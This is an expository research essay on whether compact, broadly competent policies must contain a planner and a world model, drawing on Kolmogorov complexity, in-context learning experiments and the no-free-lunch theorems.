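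Even with unlimited time, no computable learner can be both short and universal. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proves this for programs that predict the next bit of a sequence. For any such predictor, another program can run it at each step and output the opposite of the bit it predicts. The predictor gets every bit of the resulting sequence wrong, and the program that generates the sequence is barely longer than the predictor. A predictor that can eventually learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n.

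A 5,000-bit predictor must fail on some sequence that takes little more than 5,000 bits to describe, but it can succeed on others that are far more complex. Legg points out that a simple predictor can learn any string that repeats endlessly, however long the repeated part is. A city is similarly easy to learn because its roads stay the same between visits. So whether a short learning procedure is enough depends on the kind of regularity its environments have.

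A universal learner doesn't need a world model. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIQI, an agent that predicts only its own future rewards and never simulates the environment or plans ahead. For each available action, it predicts the total reward over a fixed number of steps, using a weighted mixture of predictors that it updates with experience. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction and occasionally takes a random one. Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI's performance eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible.

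The proof requires the mixture to include the correct predictor, which itself depends on AIQI's behaviour. The known way to meet this condition relies on an idealized device called a reflective oracle. An earlier agent, Self-AIXI, has a world model but does not plan. So among universal agents with short definitions, some have both a world model and a planner, Self-AIXI has only a world model, and AIQI has neither, though all of them have a learning procedure.

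Having no model puts AIQI at a disadvantage when it learns from another agent's history. If it learns from the record of a bad driver, for example, it estimates how well each turn works out when more bad driving follows. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail to find a good policy from another agent's history in cases where AIXI succeeds.

### A controller that consults a model

Schmidhuber (2015), in *On Learning to Think*, proposes a system with a separate world model and controller. The model is a large network that learns to predict what the system will observe, given its past observations and actions. Its training aims to minimize

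bits to specify the model + bits to record where its predictions were wrong

so the model becomes a compressed version of everything the system has experienced. The system then freezes the model and trains a much smaller network, the controller, to earn rewards. The controller can send signals into the model and read signals from it, and it has to learn which signals are useful.

Schmidhuber uses conditional complexity to argue for a controller that can reuse what its world model has learned. If q is a good controller and p is the world model's program, K(q|p) may be much smaller than K(q), and a search that starts with short programs will then find q much sooner. If q takes 50 bits from scratch but only 20 given the model, the search has about a billion times fewer programs to try. In Schmidhuber's example, the model has learned from videos of people putting toys in boxes, and the controller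 must make a robot do the same. The robot's arms differ from human arms, but the model already represents typical movements that the controller can use.

Here the model is the large shared part, and each controller adds relatively little. The controller need not be a planner in the usual sense. It could use the model to simulate possible futures step by step, but Schmidhuber hopes it would find shortcuts, such as activating the model's representation of an abstract event to find out what usually follows. Planning routines could be shared too, since one can freeze the existing controller and add new units that call on it for a later task.

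Like Baum, Schmidhuber assumes separate parts rather than deriving them from a limit on length. The proposal also offers an argument but no experiments. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the model may be hard for a controller to exploit, and that the controller may learn to ignore it.

### Sharing knowledge without planning

A policy can also share knowledge of the world in a form that requires little or no planning. A goal-conditioned value function gives the value of each action in each state for each goal. In the city, it could give the length of the shortest route from each junction to each destination through each exit. The driver would compare four numbers and take the exit with the smallest. There are about 4 million combinations of junction, exit and destination, so at four bits per distance the full table takes about 16 million bits.

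The table's shortest description is far smaller than the 16 million bits needed to store it in full. A program can calculate every distance from the map, and it can also recover the map from the distances, because an exit with a distance of one road leads straight to the destination. The shortest descriptions of the table and the map therefore differ in length by at most a few thousand bits. A preference for short descriptions can rule out storing the full table, but it hardly distinguishes between a compressed value function and a map with a search.

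Successor features, which *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced, are predictions that serve many goals at once. They start from a few measurable features of each step, such as whether the driver passes a bakery or pays a toll. For a fixed policy π, the successor features ψ(s,a) are the expected totals of these features after taking action a in state s and then following π, with later steps counting for less. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w, the value of the action is

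Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a) · w

Suppose one exit leads on average to two bakeries and one toll, and another to one bakery and no tolls. A driver who values a bakery at 1 and a toll at −3 scores the exits at −1 and 1, and takes the second. If the driver instead values a toll at −0.5, the scores are 1.5 and 1, and the first exit is better. The driver can adopt new preferences by changing these two values, without planning again.

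Storing three eight-bit successor features for each of the 4,000 combinations of junction and exit takes 96,000 bits for one driving habit. That is more than twice the length of the map and search, and it covers only goals that those features can express. An older version, the successor representation, records for each state how often the policy will go on to visit every other state. For 1,000 junctions, it would take 8 million bits per habit. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) explains that successor features generalize the successor representation and separate the reward from the environment's dynamics.

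A driver with several stored policies can take the exit that scores highest under any of them. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) shows that this method is guaranteed to do at least as well as following any one of those policies. It may still do worse than the best route, because each score assumes that the driver will return to a stored policy after that exit.

Value equivalence lets an agent keep its planner but use a smaller model. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm et al., 2020) defines two models as value equivalent for a set of policies and value functions if they give the same Bellman updates. A Bellman update estimates a state's value by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the states the policy may reach next. A model can leave out anything that doesn't affect these updates. *Proper Value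 Equivalence* (2021) contrasts this with older methods, which don't account for how the model will be used and so may waste capacity on irrelevant details.

For one destination, the shortest routes use at most 999 of the city's 2,000 roads, so a driver who follows them can leave the other roads off the map. The map is then about 20,000 bits, still ten times the length of the table for that destination. The possible saving shrinks as the number of destinations grows. Each road is the shortest way between the junctions at its ends, so a driver who must take the shortest route between any two junctions needs the whole map.

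| Design | Goals it covers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Full map and search | All destinations | 42,000 |
| Written-out goal-conditioned value function | All destinations | about 16,000,000 |
| Successor features for one driving habit | Preferences over three features | 96,000 |
| Value-equivalent map and search | One destination | about 22,000 |

Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence underlies the success of several systems, including MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and searches with it. A policy with many goals can thus gain from a shared model that omits much of the environment, but it gains least when its goals are most varied.

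### Whether simplicity identifies the parts

All these comparisons assume that one can tell which bits belong to which part. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine the related problem of inferring what people want from what they do. They treat a person's policy as the output of a planner applied to a reward function. The planner includes the person's biases and mistakes, and the reward function scores each action in each state.

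Suppose that a driver always takes the shortest route to the station. The natural explanation is a competent planner with a reward for reaching the station. But the following pairs produce exactly the same turns:

- a planner that ignores rewards and always outputs these turns, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each of these turns and 0 for any other
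- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for each of these turns and 0 for any other

These degenerate pairs are nearly as short as any pair that produces the policy can be. Applying a planner to a reward function takes only a short program, so no such pair can be much shorter than the policy, and each degenerate pair is just the policy with a few extra instructions. Reversing the signs in the natural explanation also adds little length. The reversed explanation describes a driver who wants to avoid the station but plans so badly that they always take the shortest route to it.

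Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, on less formal grounds, that the explanation people would endorse is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify human biases in detail. For example, it has to specify why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

One reply is that the natural explanation might itself be the shortest way to produce the policy. If the shortest program for the driver's turns consisted of a map, a search routine and the station's location, the degenerate pairs would have to contain that whole program, so they would be slightly longer and the conjecture would be false. The reversed pair would remain, however, and a difference of a few bits could depend on the programming language.

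Another reply is to count running time as well as length. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't rule out the planner that ignores rewards, since it runs about as fast as the policy. The other two degenerate pairs also survive if the planner can read the reward function's code.

Looking inside the system can help more, because different algorithms can produce the same action. In one example, Alice calls a bet at poker. One possible algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, which suggests that she wants money. Another estimates that chance from her opponent's confident behaviour and calls if it is below one half, which suggests that she wants her opponent to win. This evidence depends on knowing that the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance.

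The result is weaker for policies that receive their goals as input. Observing such a policy with many known goals rules out a planner that ignores its goal, because that planner couldn't produce different routes to 1,000 destinations.

The theorem does not directly cover the split between planner and world model, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the environment is known and infer only the planner and the reward. But the same construction applies to it. One could count all 42,000 bits of the city program as the planner and leave the model empty. Or the map could list every exit under the wrong number, and the planner could correct the numbers before using them. These versions have almost the same total length, so a preference for short policies doesn't favour any of them.

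A model's predictions can be checked against the environment, which gives the split between planner and model a test that the split between planner and reward lacks. An empty model makes no predictions. In a route-finding program, a map with the wrong exit numbers makes false predictions unless the part of the program that reads it can correct them. An experimenter can also replace the map with one of another city. If the rest of the program then finds good routes there, it works as a planner separate from the map. This experiment requires a separate map, so it can't be run if the whole program counts as the planner.

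## How the choice of environments changes the result

A policy for one city gains most from sharing a map across its tasks, but if the policy must cover a hundred unrelated cities, the only thing it can share across them is a planner. "Competent across many tasks" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks and how much each one counts.

### Many mazes, one rule

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair uses mazes without loops to explain why the set of environments must be diverse. Such a maze has exactly one route between any two places. A walker who always keeps the left hand on the wall goes along each corridor at most once in each direction, and so must reach the end. A 10 by 10 grid has more than 10⁴² such mazes, and this rule solves every one within 198 moves.

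Suppose the walker observes only whether each of three directions (left, ahead and right) is open. A lookup table with a two-bit move for each of the eight possible observations takes 16 bits, yet this policy succeeds in more than 10⁴² environments. It can be so small because it ignores everything except the latest observation.

Small changes to the tasks make the wall-following rule fail. If the maze has loops and the goal is in the middle, the walls around the goal may not connect to the wall the walker is following, in which case the walker circles back to the start. If success means taking the shortest route, the rule usually fails even without loops, because it explores dead ends. But a policy that receives a map of a loop-free maze can still find the shortest route without comparing routes, by blocking off dead ends one after another until only that route remains.

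How likely each type of maze is also matters. If 99% of the mazes have no loops and the rule fails in all the others, it still succeeds 99% of the time on average. Only a stricter standard, such as success in every maze, would exclude it.

### When search pays for itself

Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of how diversity could favour search. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. These bits measure the effort of selecting a policy, not the length of its program. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N different instances. It can tune the policy for each instance, or it can build a policy that does x bits of optimization itself whenever it runs, which costs f(x) bits. If training divides the remaining bits equally among the instances, each instance receives

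(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total, and the model assumes that training selects the x that makes this total largest.

Let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 50x. Training can then afford at most 20 bits of search.

| Instances (N) | Bits per instance with no search | Bits per instance with the most search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 |

The best policy uses no search below 50 instances and full search above 50, because f(x) is linear. If f(x) were x², a weak searcher would take few bits to describe, and even with 10 instances the best choice would include 5 bits of search, for a total of 102.5 bits.

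The model's conclusion depends on assuming that every instance needs a completely different policy and that the amount of tuning needed to build a searcher doesn't depend on N. In the loop-free mazes, one rule solves every maze, so N is effectively 1. All 1,000 bits of tuning then help in every maze, and search has no benefit however many mazes there are.

The searcher's cost might also rise with N, for example if training had to supply a separate model for each instance. With f(x) = cNx, the total becomes

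P/N + (1 − c)x

and search is worthwhile whenever c is below 1, whether there are ten instances or a million. A planner with a stored map of each unrelated city is close to this case. A program that explores a city and draws its own map fits the original assumption better. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the cost won't be completely independent of N, and that N itself is vague, because one can divide an environment into instances at several levels of detail.

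"Risks from Learned Optimization" suggests that narrow training tasks would make learned search less likely, for instance if developers built many specialized AI services instead of one general system. It also suggests that having people in the environment could make learned search more likely. People plan, so a system that predicts them well may need machinery for reasoning about plans, which it could reuse to make its own plans.

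### Weighting environments by simplicity

An infinite set of environments can't have equal probabilities, and an equal average over all possible environments runs into the no-free-lunch objection. Altair suggests giving more weight to environments with shorter descriptions. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had done this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of a policy π is

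Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum covers all computable environments μ, and V is the expected reward on a scale from 0 to 1, with later rewards counting for less.

The weights add up to at most 1, so a finite number of environments carries nearly all the weight. A policy can therefore come close to the best score while failing in every other environment. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a lookup table can come arbitrarily close to the best score. If each step's reward counts 10% less than the previous step's, everything after the first 100 steps makes up less than 0.003% of the total, so a table covering those steps is enough. With ten possible observations at each step, it would have about 10¹⁰⁰ entries. The performance requirement therefore doesn't exclude tables, even when it covers every computable environment.

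The programming language matters much more here than it does for K. A change of language that adds C bits to K divides a weight of 2^(−K) by 2^C, which is about 10³⁰ when C is 100 bits.

For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, Leike and Hutter construct a language in which that policy scores within any chosen margin of the maximum. About half of the weight goes to a single environment. This environment behaves like the usual mixture of environments until the agent departs from the policy, and from then on it gives no reward. The usual environments share a weight of about ε/2, for a small number ε. An agent that departs from the policy can therefore expect a reward of less than ε, so following the policy is best as long as its expected reward is greater than ε.

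A change of language can also reverse the ranking. AIXI is the theoretical agent with the best possible score in the language it was built for. Another language can give a weight of 0.999 to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to no reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999.

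Such languages are hard to dismiss as too far from ordinary ones, because with ε at one in a thousand, the language that favours a chosen policy makes programs for the usual environments only about 10 bits longer. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short translations between the chosen language and a reference language, but this moves the problem to the choice of reference. They also describe Markus Müller's attempt to find a natural choice of language, which failed because the probability distribution it required doesn't exist.

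Any practical test has to approximate the measure, because a program can compute it only in the limit, as Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents over a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that motivates the weights.

Which general policy is simplest depends on the description language, since changing the language can change each policy's length by up to a constant. If the language also determines the weights on environments, it determines which policies count as general, and a change of language can make almost any policy qualify. For example, if the language gives most of the weight to environments that reward doing nothing, a policy a few bits long, with no planner or world model, scores close to the maximum.

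Restricting the environments can remove part of the problem, because the constructions rely on mistakes that no later action can repair. In their theorem about world models, Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent observes the exact state and can always get from any state to any other. If the agent also gives enough weight to the distant future, the best policy under any weighting that excludes no environment eventually does as well as if the agent had known the environment from the start.

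### Experiments that vary the number of tasks

A network's training data determine its tasks and their probabilities, so researchers can change the data and see what the network does. Many such experiments study in-context learning, in which a network with fixed parameters uses examples of a task in its input to answer the next question.

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, made many tasks from one collection of handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels and reassigning the ten labels differently for each task. When trained on few tasks, the network memorized them all, and seeing examples did not improve its answers. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task it was facing. With at least 8,192 tasks, it could learn new ones. After 99 examples of a new task, it correctly labelled 74% of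 digits and 62% of pictures of clothing, although it had trained only on digits. A network that received one image at a time, without examples, never progressed beyond memorizing, and the number of tasks it could fit rose in proportion to its size.

Task probabilities mattered in this experiment too. With too many equally likely tasks, training made almost no progress for tens of thousands of steps. When Kirsch and colleagues kept the labels in one fixed order for part of each training batch, the delay disappeared, and the network still generalized.

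Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used tasks for which they could calculate the best possible answers. Each task was a hidden list of eight coefficients. The network saw up to 16 examples, each with eight numbers and their weighted sum plus some noise, and had to predict the sum for new numbers. There are two ideal methods:

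- **Memorizing:** store the coefficients of every training task, and average them with weights that depend on how well each task fits the examples.
- **Generalizing:** estimate new coefficients directly from the examples by ridge regression, a standard method that fits a line or plane while keeping the coefficients small.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network matched the memorizing method and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more data for each task brought the network closer to the memorizing method. Above that threshold, more data brought it closer to ridge regression, even though memorizing would have given a lower training error.

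Lack of space alone doesn't explain the threshold. A list of 32,768 tasks contains about 262,000 coefficients, or 2.1 million bits at eight bits each. The network had roughly 1.6 million parameters, which could hold about 5.7 million bits at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. Size still had some effect, since a network with about an eighth as many parameters had a threshold about an eighth as high, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. But widening the larger network didn't move its threshold. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse. Doubling the number of coefficients roughly doubled the threshold, while the volume of possible tasks grew exponentially with that number.

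Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the change as a trade-off between fit and complexity. They treat a network's output as a weighted average of the two methods' answers, with log-odds in favour of memorizing of

γ s^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

Here s is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizer's average error is on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing methods, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing the code and data that each method needs. The other three numbers come from fitting the formula to 11 training runs.

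Early in training, the complexity term is larger, so the network uses the general method. The fit term grows with training and can eventually overtake it, which explains why some networks generalize for a while and then memorize. More tasks delay this because memorizing them requires storing a longer list. If α is one half, doubling the complexity term quadruples the number of steps before the network switches to memorizing. The formula closely matched the networks' predictions in regression, in a classification task, and in a task of predicting draws from urns of coloured balls. Wider networks had a weaker penalty on complexity and memorized more.

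On this account, the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found may reflect only a long delay before networks return to memorizing their training tasks. Raventós and colleagues concluded that networks trained on more tasks than the threshold move steadily towards ridge regression, but Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks drift slowly back towards memorizing even with many tasks. The formula's agreement with the networks is good evidence that the trade-off describes their behaviour, but the complexity estimates are weaker evidence about the mechanism. Wurgaft and colleagues call the simple relation they assume between a solution's compressed size and how complex it is for a network a crucial limitation.

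In *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) derive the timing without estimating Kolmogorov complexity or fitting any parameters. Each of their documents has one of D topics, and a topic specifies how often each of V words occurs. The best method for a new topic is to predict each word in proportion to its count plus one. If V is 32, a word that has occurred 3 times in the first 8 words has a predicted probability of (3 + 1)/(8 + 32), or 10%. The best method for the training topics is to store them all and infer which one the document has.

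With D topics, a vocabulary of V words and documents of T words, the general method should appear after about V²/(2TG) documents, where G is its average improvement over guessing every word with equal probability. The specialized method should take over at about DV/T documents, when the training data contain about as many words as the topics have parameters. For a vocabulary of 32 words, 512 topics and documents of 128 words, the two points are roughly 20 and 128 documents. Ten times as many topics would move the second point to 1,280 but leave the first unchanged, since it doesn't depend on the number of topics. Trained networks followed both formulas, and their predictions for new topics became worse once they specialized.

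Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that a network will lose the general method as its data grow, unless a limit on parameters or training prevents this. A size limit, the first premise of the five-step argument, could therefore determine whether the network keeps the general method.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, report signs of such a limit. Their tasks were Markov chains with ten states, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. A small network memorized the chains when there were fewer than about 94, but with more it learned a general method first and memorized them later. The delay before memorization grew so fast with the number of chains that they estimate a second threshold at about 7,000, above which the network would never memorize them. Memorizing that many chains would require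 storing 630,000 separate probabilities.

The lower threshold depends on more than the tasks. It doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the general method, and rose tenfold when they gave the network information about which chain it was seeing. They explain these changes by a race between the two methods, in which the first to become useful suppresses the other.

In simplified models, the result can change with far fewer tasks. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), error on new tasks rises during training with 10 tasks but falls steadily with 100. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares pools of 24 to 192 tasks, with the total amount of data fixed, and finds that larger pools narrow the performance gap between familiar and new tasks. Larger pools also made one of its two learners less accurate on familiar tasks.

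Counting tasks is only one way to measure diversity. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines it by the low-dimensional subspaces the tasks come from. A network trained on tasks that are suitably diverse in this sense can succeed on tasks that had zero probability in training. By contrast, 10⁴² of the loop-free mazes can add nothing that the wall-following rule doesn't already handle.

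### Search or a better estimator

Most of the general methods that these researchers identified are estimators. Ridge regression calculates the coefficients w from the examples' inputs X and answers y in one fixed series of operations,

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where σ² is the amount of noise and I is the identity matrix. The add-one rule counts words. The network trained on Markov chains finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came next. None of these methods generates alternatives and scores them.

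The memorizing method is closer to "search" in the narrow sense because it compares every stored task with the examples, scoring 16,384 candidates when there are 16,384 regression tasks. Greater diversity therefore moved the network away from the more search-like method. Ridge regression counts as search only in Wentworth's broad sense. Kirsch and colleagues show that accuracy on the digit tasks improves with more examples, which establishes that the network learns but not how it learns.

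The networks also had nothing to plan, because their answers didn't affect what they saw next. The results support the step from many stored answers to one shared procedure, and they are closer to evidence of a world model than of a planner. An estimate of the eight coefficients is a small model of the current task, which the network builds from its input much as the driver in an unknown city draws a map.

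Even the general method depends on the family of tasks. Ridge regression is best when the coefficients follow a bell curve. When Raventós and colleagues drew them from a Laplace distribution, which produces more values near zero and more extreme values, the network learned the best estimator for that distribution. The add-one rule likewise assumes that every possible set of word frequencies is equally likely beforehand, and it can be a poor choice where a few words dominate every topic.

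## The no-free-lunch objection

Ridge regression and the add-one rule each suit one family of tasks and can do badly on others. The no-free-lunch theorems extend this to every method of learning or search. No method does better than guessing when its performance is averaged over all possible problems, weighted equally. If "many tasks" means all possible tasks, then no policy is both compact and competent, so there is no policy to which the argument about planners applies.

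### Sixteen targets

Suppose a policy faces four situations with two possible actions in each, exactly one of which is right. Call the list of right actions the target. There are 2⁴, or 16, possible targets. A policy that doesn't learn is also a list of four actions. It matches one target in all four situations, four targets in three, six in two, four in one, and one in none. Averaged over the 16 targets, any policy chooses the right action in two of the four situations.

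Learning from examples doesn't raise this average for unseen situations. If the policy has seen the right action in three situations, two targets remain, and they assign different actions to the fourth. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the general count. With n situations, k actions and m answers seen, kⁿ⁻ᵐ targets remain, and in any unseen situation each action is right for exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them.

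*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) states the result for pairs of learning algorithms in terms of off-training-set error, which is the error in situations that were not among the training examples. If all mistakes count the same, then, loosely speaking, each algorithm has the lower expected error on as many targets as the other. Even cross-validation, in which a researcher holds back some examples and picks the algorithm that does best on them, works only as well on average as picking the algorithm that does worst on them.

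Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, prove a similar theorem for search. Their search algorithms choose points from a finite set one at a time, never choosing the same point twice, and learn a value at each point. The points might be plans, and the values how well the plans work. For any two algorithms a and b and any number of steps m,

Σ P(v | f, m, a) = Σ P(v | f, m, b)

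where v is a sequence of m values and each sum covers every function f from points to possible values. Any measure of performance that depends only on the values found therefore has the same average for both algorithms.

The theorem is easy to prove for the 16 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of four points. The first point an algorithm checks has the value 0 under eight of the functions and 1 under the other eight. The algorithm may use that value to choose its second point, but whichever point it chooses, the value there splits the remaining eight functions into four and four. After four points, each of the 16 possible sequences of values has come from exactly one function. Every algorithm therefore finds its first 1 on the first try for eight functions, on the second for four, on the third for two and on the fourth for one, and it never finds a 1 for the remaining function. This is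 true whether the algorithm was designed to look for high values or low ones.

### No short policy for a random target

These averages don't rule out that each target has some short policy that suits it. But a target drawn at random almost certainly has none, because almost all tables are incompressible, like records of coin tosses.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, turn this into a limit on accuracy. Suppose that the right answers in n situations are random choices among C options. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor p then has an average loss, in bits per answer, of at least

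log₂ C − (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c) / n

where log₂ C is the loss from pure guessing and c is a constant. For a policy of 10,000 bits, with two actions and a million situations, the loss is at least about 0.99 bits out of 1. Such a policy can be right in at most about 56% of the situations. The limit applies to every policy of that size, including one written by someone who knew the whole target.

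Random targets also share almost no information with one another, so a shared component would have nothing to store.

### Where the regularities come from

The five-step argument derives shared parts from generality, but the no-free-lunch theorems suggest that generality, taken far enough, has the opposite effect. As a set of tasks comes closer to covering everything possible, its tasks have less in common. A planner and a world model can exploit only the regularities of the particular environments in which the policy operates, and no planner that has to learn about its environment can do well in every possible environment.

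Wolpert and Macready express this geometrically. One list of numbers describes how an algorithm behaves on each problem, and another gives each problem's probability. The algorithm's performance is the inner product of the two lists, so it depends entirely on how well they align. Wolpert and Macready think that years of research on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, have produced algorithms aligned with the maps that researchers care about.

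Wolpert and Macready argue that the real world's structure justifies an algorithm only if someone knows what that structure is and builds it into the algorithm. Their result still holds if one averages over all probability distributions on problems instead of over the problems themselves. Knowing only that some problems are more likely than others therefore gives no reason to prefer a particular planner.

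Past success doesn't show that a policy will keep succeeding, either. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines two professors who design search algorithms, one of whom has won most of their past contests. Among the possible worlds that fit this record, the other professor wins from now on in as many as the first does. By the same reasoning, a policy's success in a thousand cities is no evidence of how it will do in the next one unless we assume something about how cities are related.

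A planner that receives a complete and correct model of its environment has nothing to guess. Given an accurate map and enough time, for example, breadth-first search finds the shortest route in any city. But for most possible environments the model has no short description, so a compact policy could not store it. And if each plan tested against the model counts as one step of search, the no-free-lunch theorem implies that, averaged over all problems, no order of testing finds a good plan sooner than any other. The planner's assumptions about its environment are therefore in the model and in the heuristics that decide which plans to test first, while exhaustive search needs hardly any.

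### When the theorems apply

In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley found exactly when the search theorem holds for a set of equally likely functions. All algorithms perform equally on the set if and only if it is closed under permutation, meaning that rearranging any function's values among the points always gives a function in the set. With four points, the four functions that equal 1 at one point and 0 elsewhere form a closed set. If we remove the function whose 1 is at the last point, the set is no longer closed, and an algorithm that checks the last point first wastes a step.

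Igel and Toussaint report in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that closed sets are rare. In the four-point case, a closed set must contain either all or none of the functions with a given number of 1s. That number ranges from zero to four, so 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets are closed. With eight points, the share is about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁵. They also extend the condition to functions with unequal probabilities. All algorithms then perform equally only if any two functions that take the same values equally often have the same probability.

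The rarity of closed sets is weak evidence on its own, because practical problems don't come from a random set of functions. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, offer a better reason to expect that the theorem doesn't apply to practical problems. In most of these problems, some points are neighbours, and the values of neighbours don't jump from one extreme to the other. A set of functions with this limit isn't closed, because rearranging the values could put the highest next to the lowest.

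The city with 1,000 junctions illustrates both cases. Suppose a player has to find a hidden destination by naming junctions, and after each guess is told how many roads separate that junction from the destination. The distances from neighbouring junctions to the destination differ by at most one road, so a player with a map can use every answer to narrow down the possibilities. A player without a map, for whom every layout and numbering of the junctions is equally likely, faces a problem that satisfies the no-free-lunch condition. No strategy then averages fewer than 500.5 guesses, so any improvement on that comes from the map.

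The theorem also leaves out the benefit of returning to a place already visited, which a policy acting in an environment can often do, because Wolpert and Macready count only distinct points. Suppose that each of four places always pays the same amount per visit, either 0 or 1 coin, and that all 16 patterns of payment are equally likely. A policy that tries the places in turn until one pays, and then stays there, earns an average of 93 coins in 100 steps. A policy that ignores the payments earns an average of 50. A record of which place paid is a very small world model, and it helps even though all 16 patterns are equally likely, because each place keeps paying the same amount. If the payments could change from step to step, and every possible sequence of payments were equally likely, the record would not help.

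### Weighting problems by simplicity

Another reply replaces equal weights with weights that favour simple problems, so that a problem that takes K bits to describe gets a weight of roughly 2⁻ᴷ. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove that some learning algorithm then does better than chance. Their first result covers problems with two possible answers, where the learner has seen all but a fixed number of situations. If there are enough situations in total, some algorithm has an expected error below one half. The proof uses only one regularity, which is that the algorithm guesses 1 everywhere if every answer so far has been 1. They call the result "extremely weak".

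Their second result is more useful. It concerns an algorithm that chooses the simplest target consistent with the examples. If the examples are a small random sample of the situations, and constants are left out, its error is at most about

2K / number of examples

where K is the complexity of the true target. With a 1,000-bit target and 100,000 random examples, the error is at most about 2%. The sample has to be well spread. Suppose the situations are the 16 binary numbers from 0000 to 1111, and the right answer is the first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight numbers will probably conclude that the answer is always 0, and it will then be wrong about all the others. No program can carry out this algorithm exactly, because it requires computing Kolmogorov complexity.

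For search, weighting by simplicity gains much less. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) prove in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that some algorithms beat others once there are enough points to search. But for every algorithm, the expected number of tries needed to find the best point still grows in proportion to the number of points. This is because some problems are simple to describe but hard to solve, and the weights give them enough probability to keep the average high. For example, a lock with a million combinations takes a short fixed description plus about 20 bits for the right combination, yet opening it takes an average of about 500,000 tries. The constant of proportionality may be tiny, however. For an algorithm that takes 100 bits to describe, the lower bound on the expected number of tries is only on the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the number of points,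 so algorithms could still differ greatly in practice.

A preference for simple environments therefore helps a world model more than it helps a planner. Enough varied experience makes a simple environment predictable, but finding an action that works may still be as hard as opening the lock. Everitt and colleagues similarly note that simplicity is enough for good results in prediction but not in optimization.

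Wolpert doesn't consider any of these results an exception to the theorems, since each assumes a particular distribution over problems and then finds that some algorithms suit it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that this assumption is very mild, because a learner needs its environment to have some structure but nobody has to specify which type. The simplicity weights don't specify a type of structure, but they are still one particular distribution. The programming language determines which problems count as simple, just as it determines which policies score well on the universal intelligence measure.

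### Simple data and simple networks

Whether real problems are simple is an empirical question, which Goldblum and colleagues tested by using trained networks to compress the labels in real datasets. For most of the tabular datasets and two standard image collections, a compressed network plus corrections for its mistakes took far fewer bits than a plain list of the labels, which would almost never happen if the labels were random.

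They also found that networks tend toward simple answers even outside the areas they were designed for. They arranged tables, including records of airline delays and ad clicks, as pixels in images and trained image-recognition networks on the results. The networks did well even though the tables had no spatial structure.

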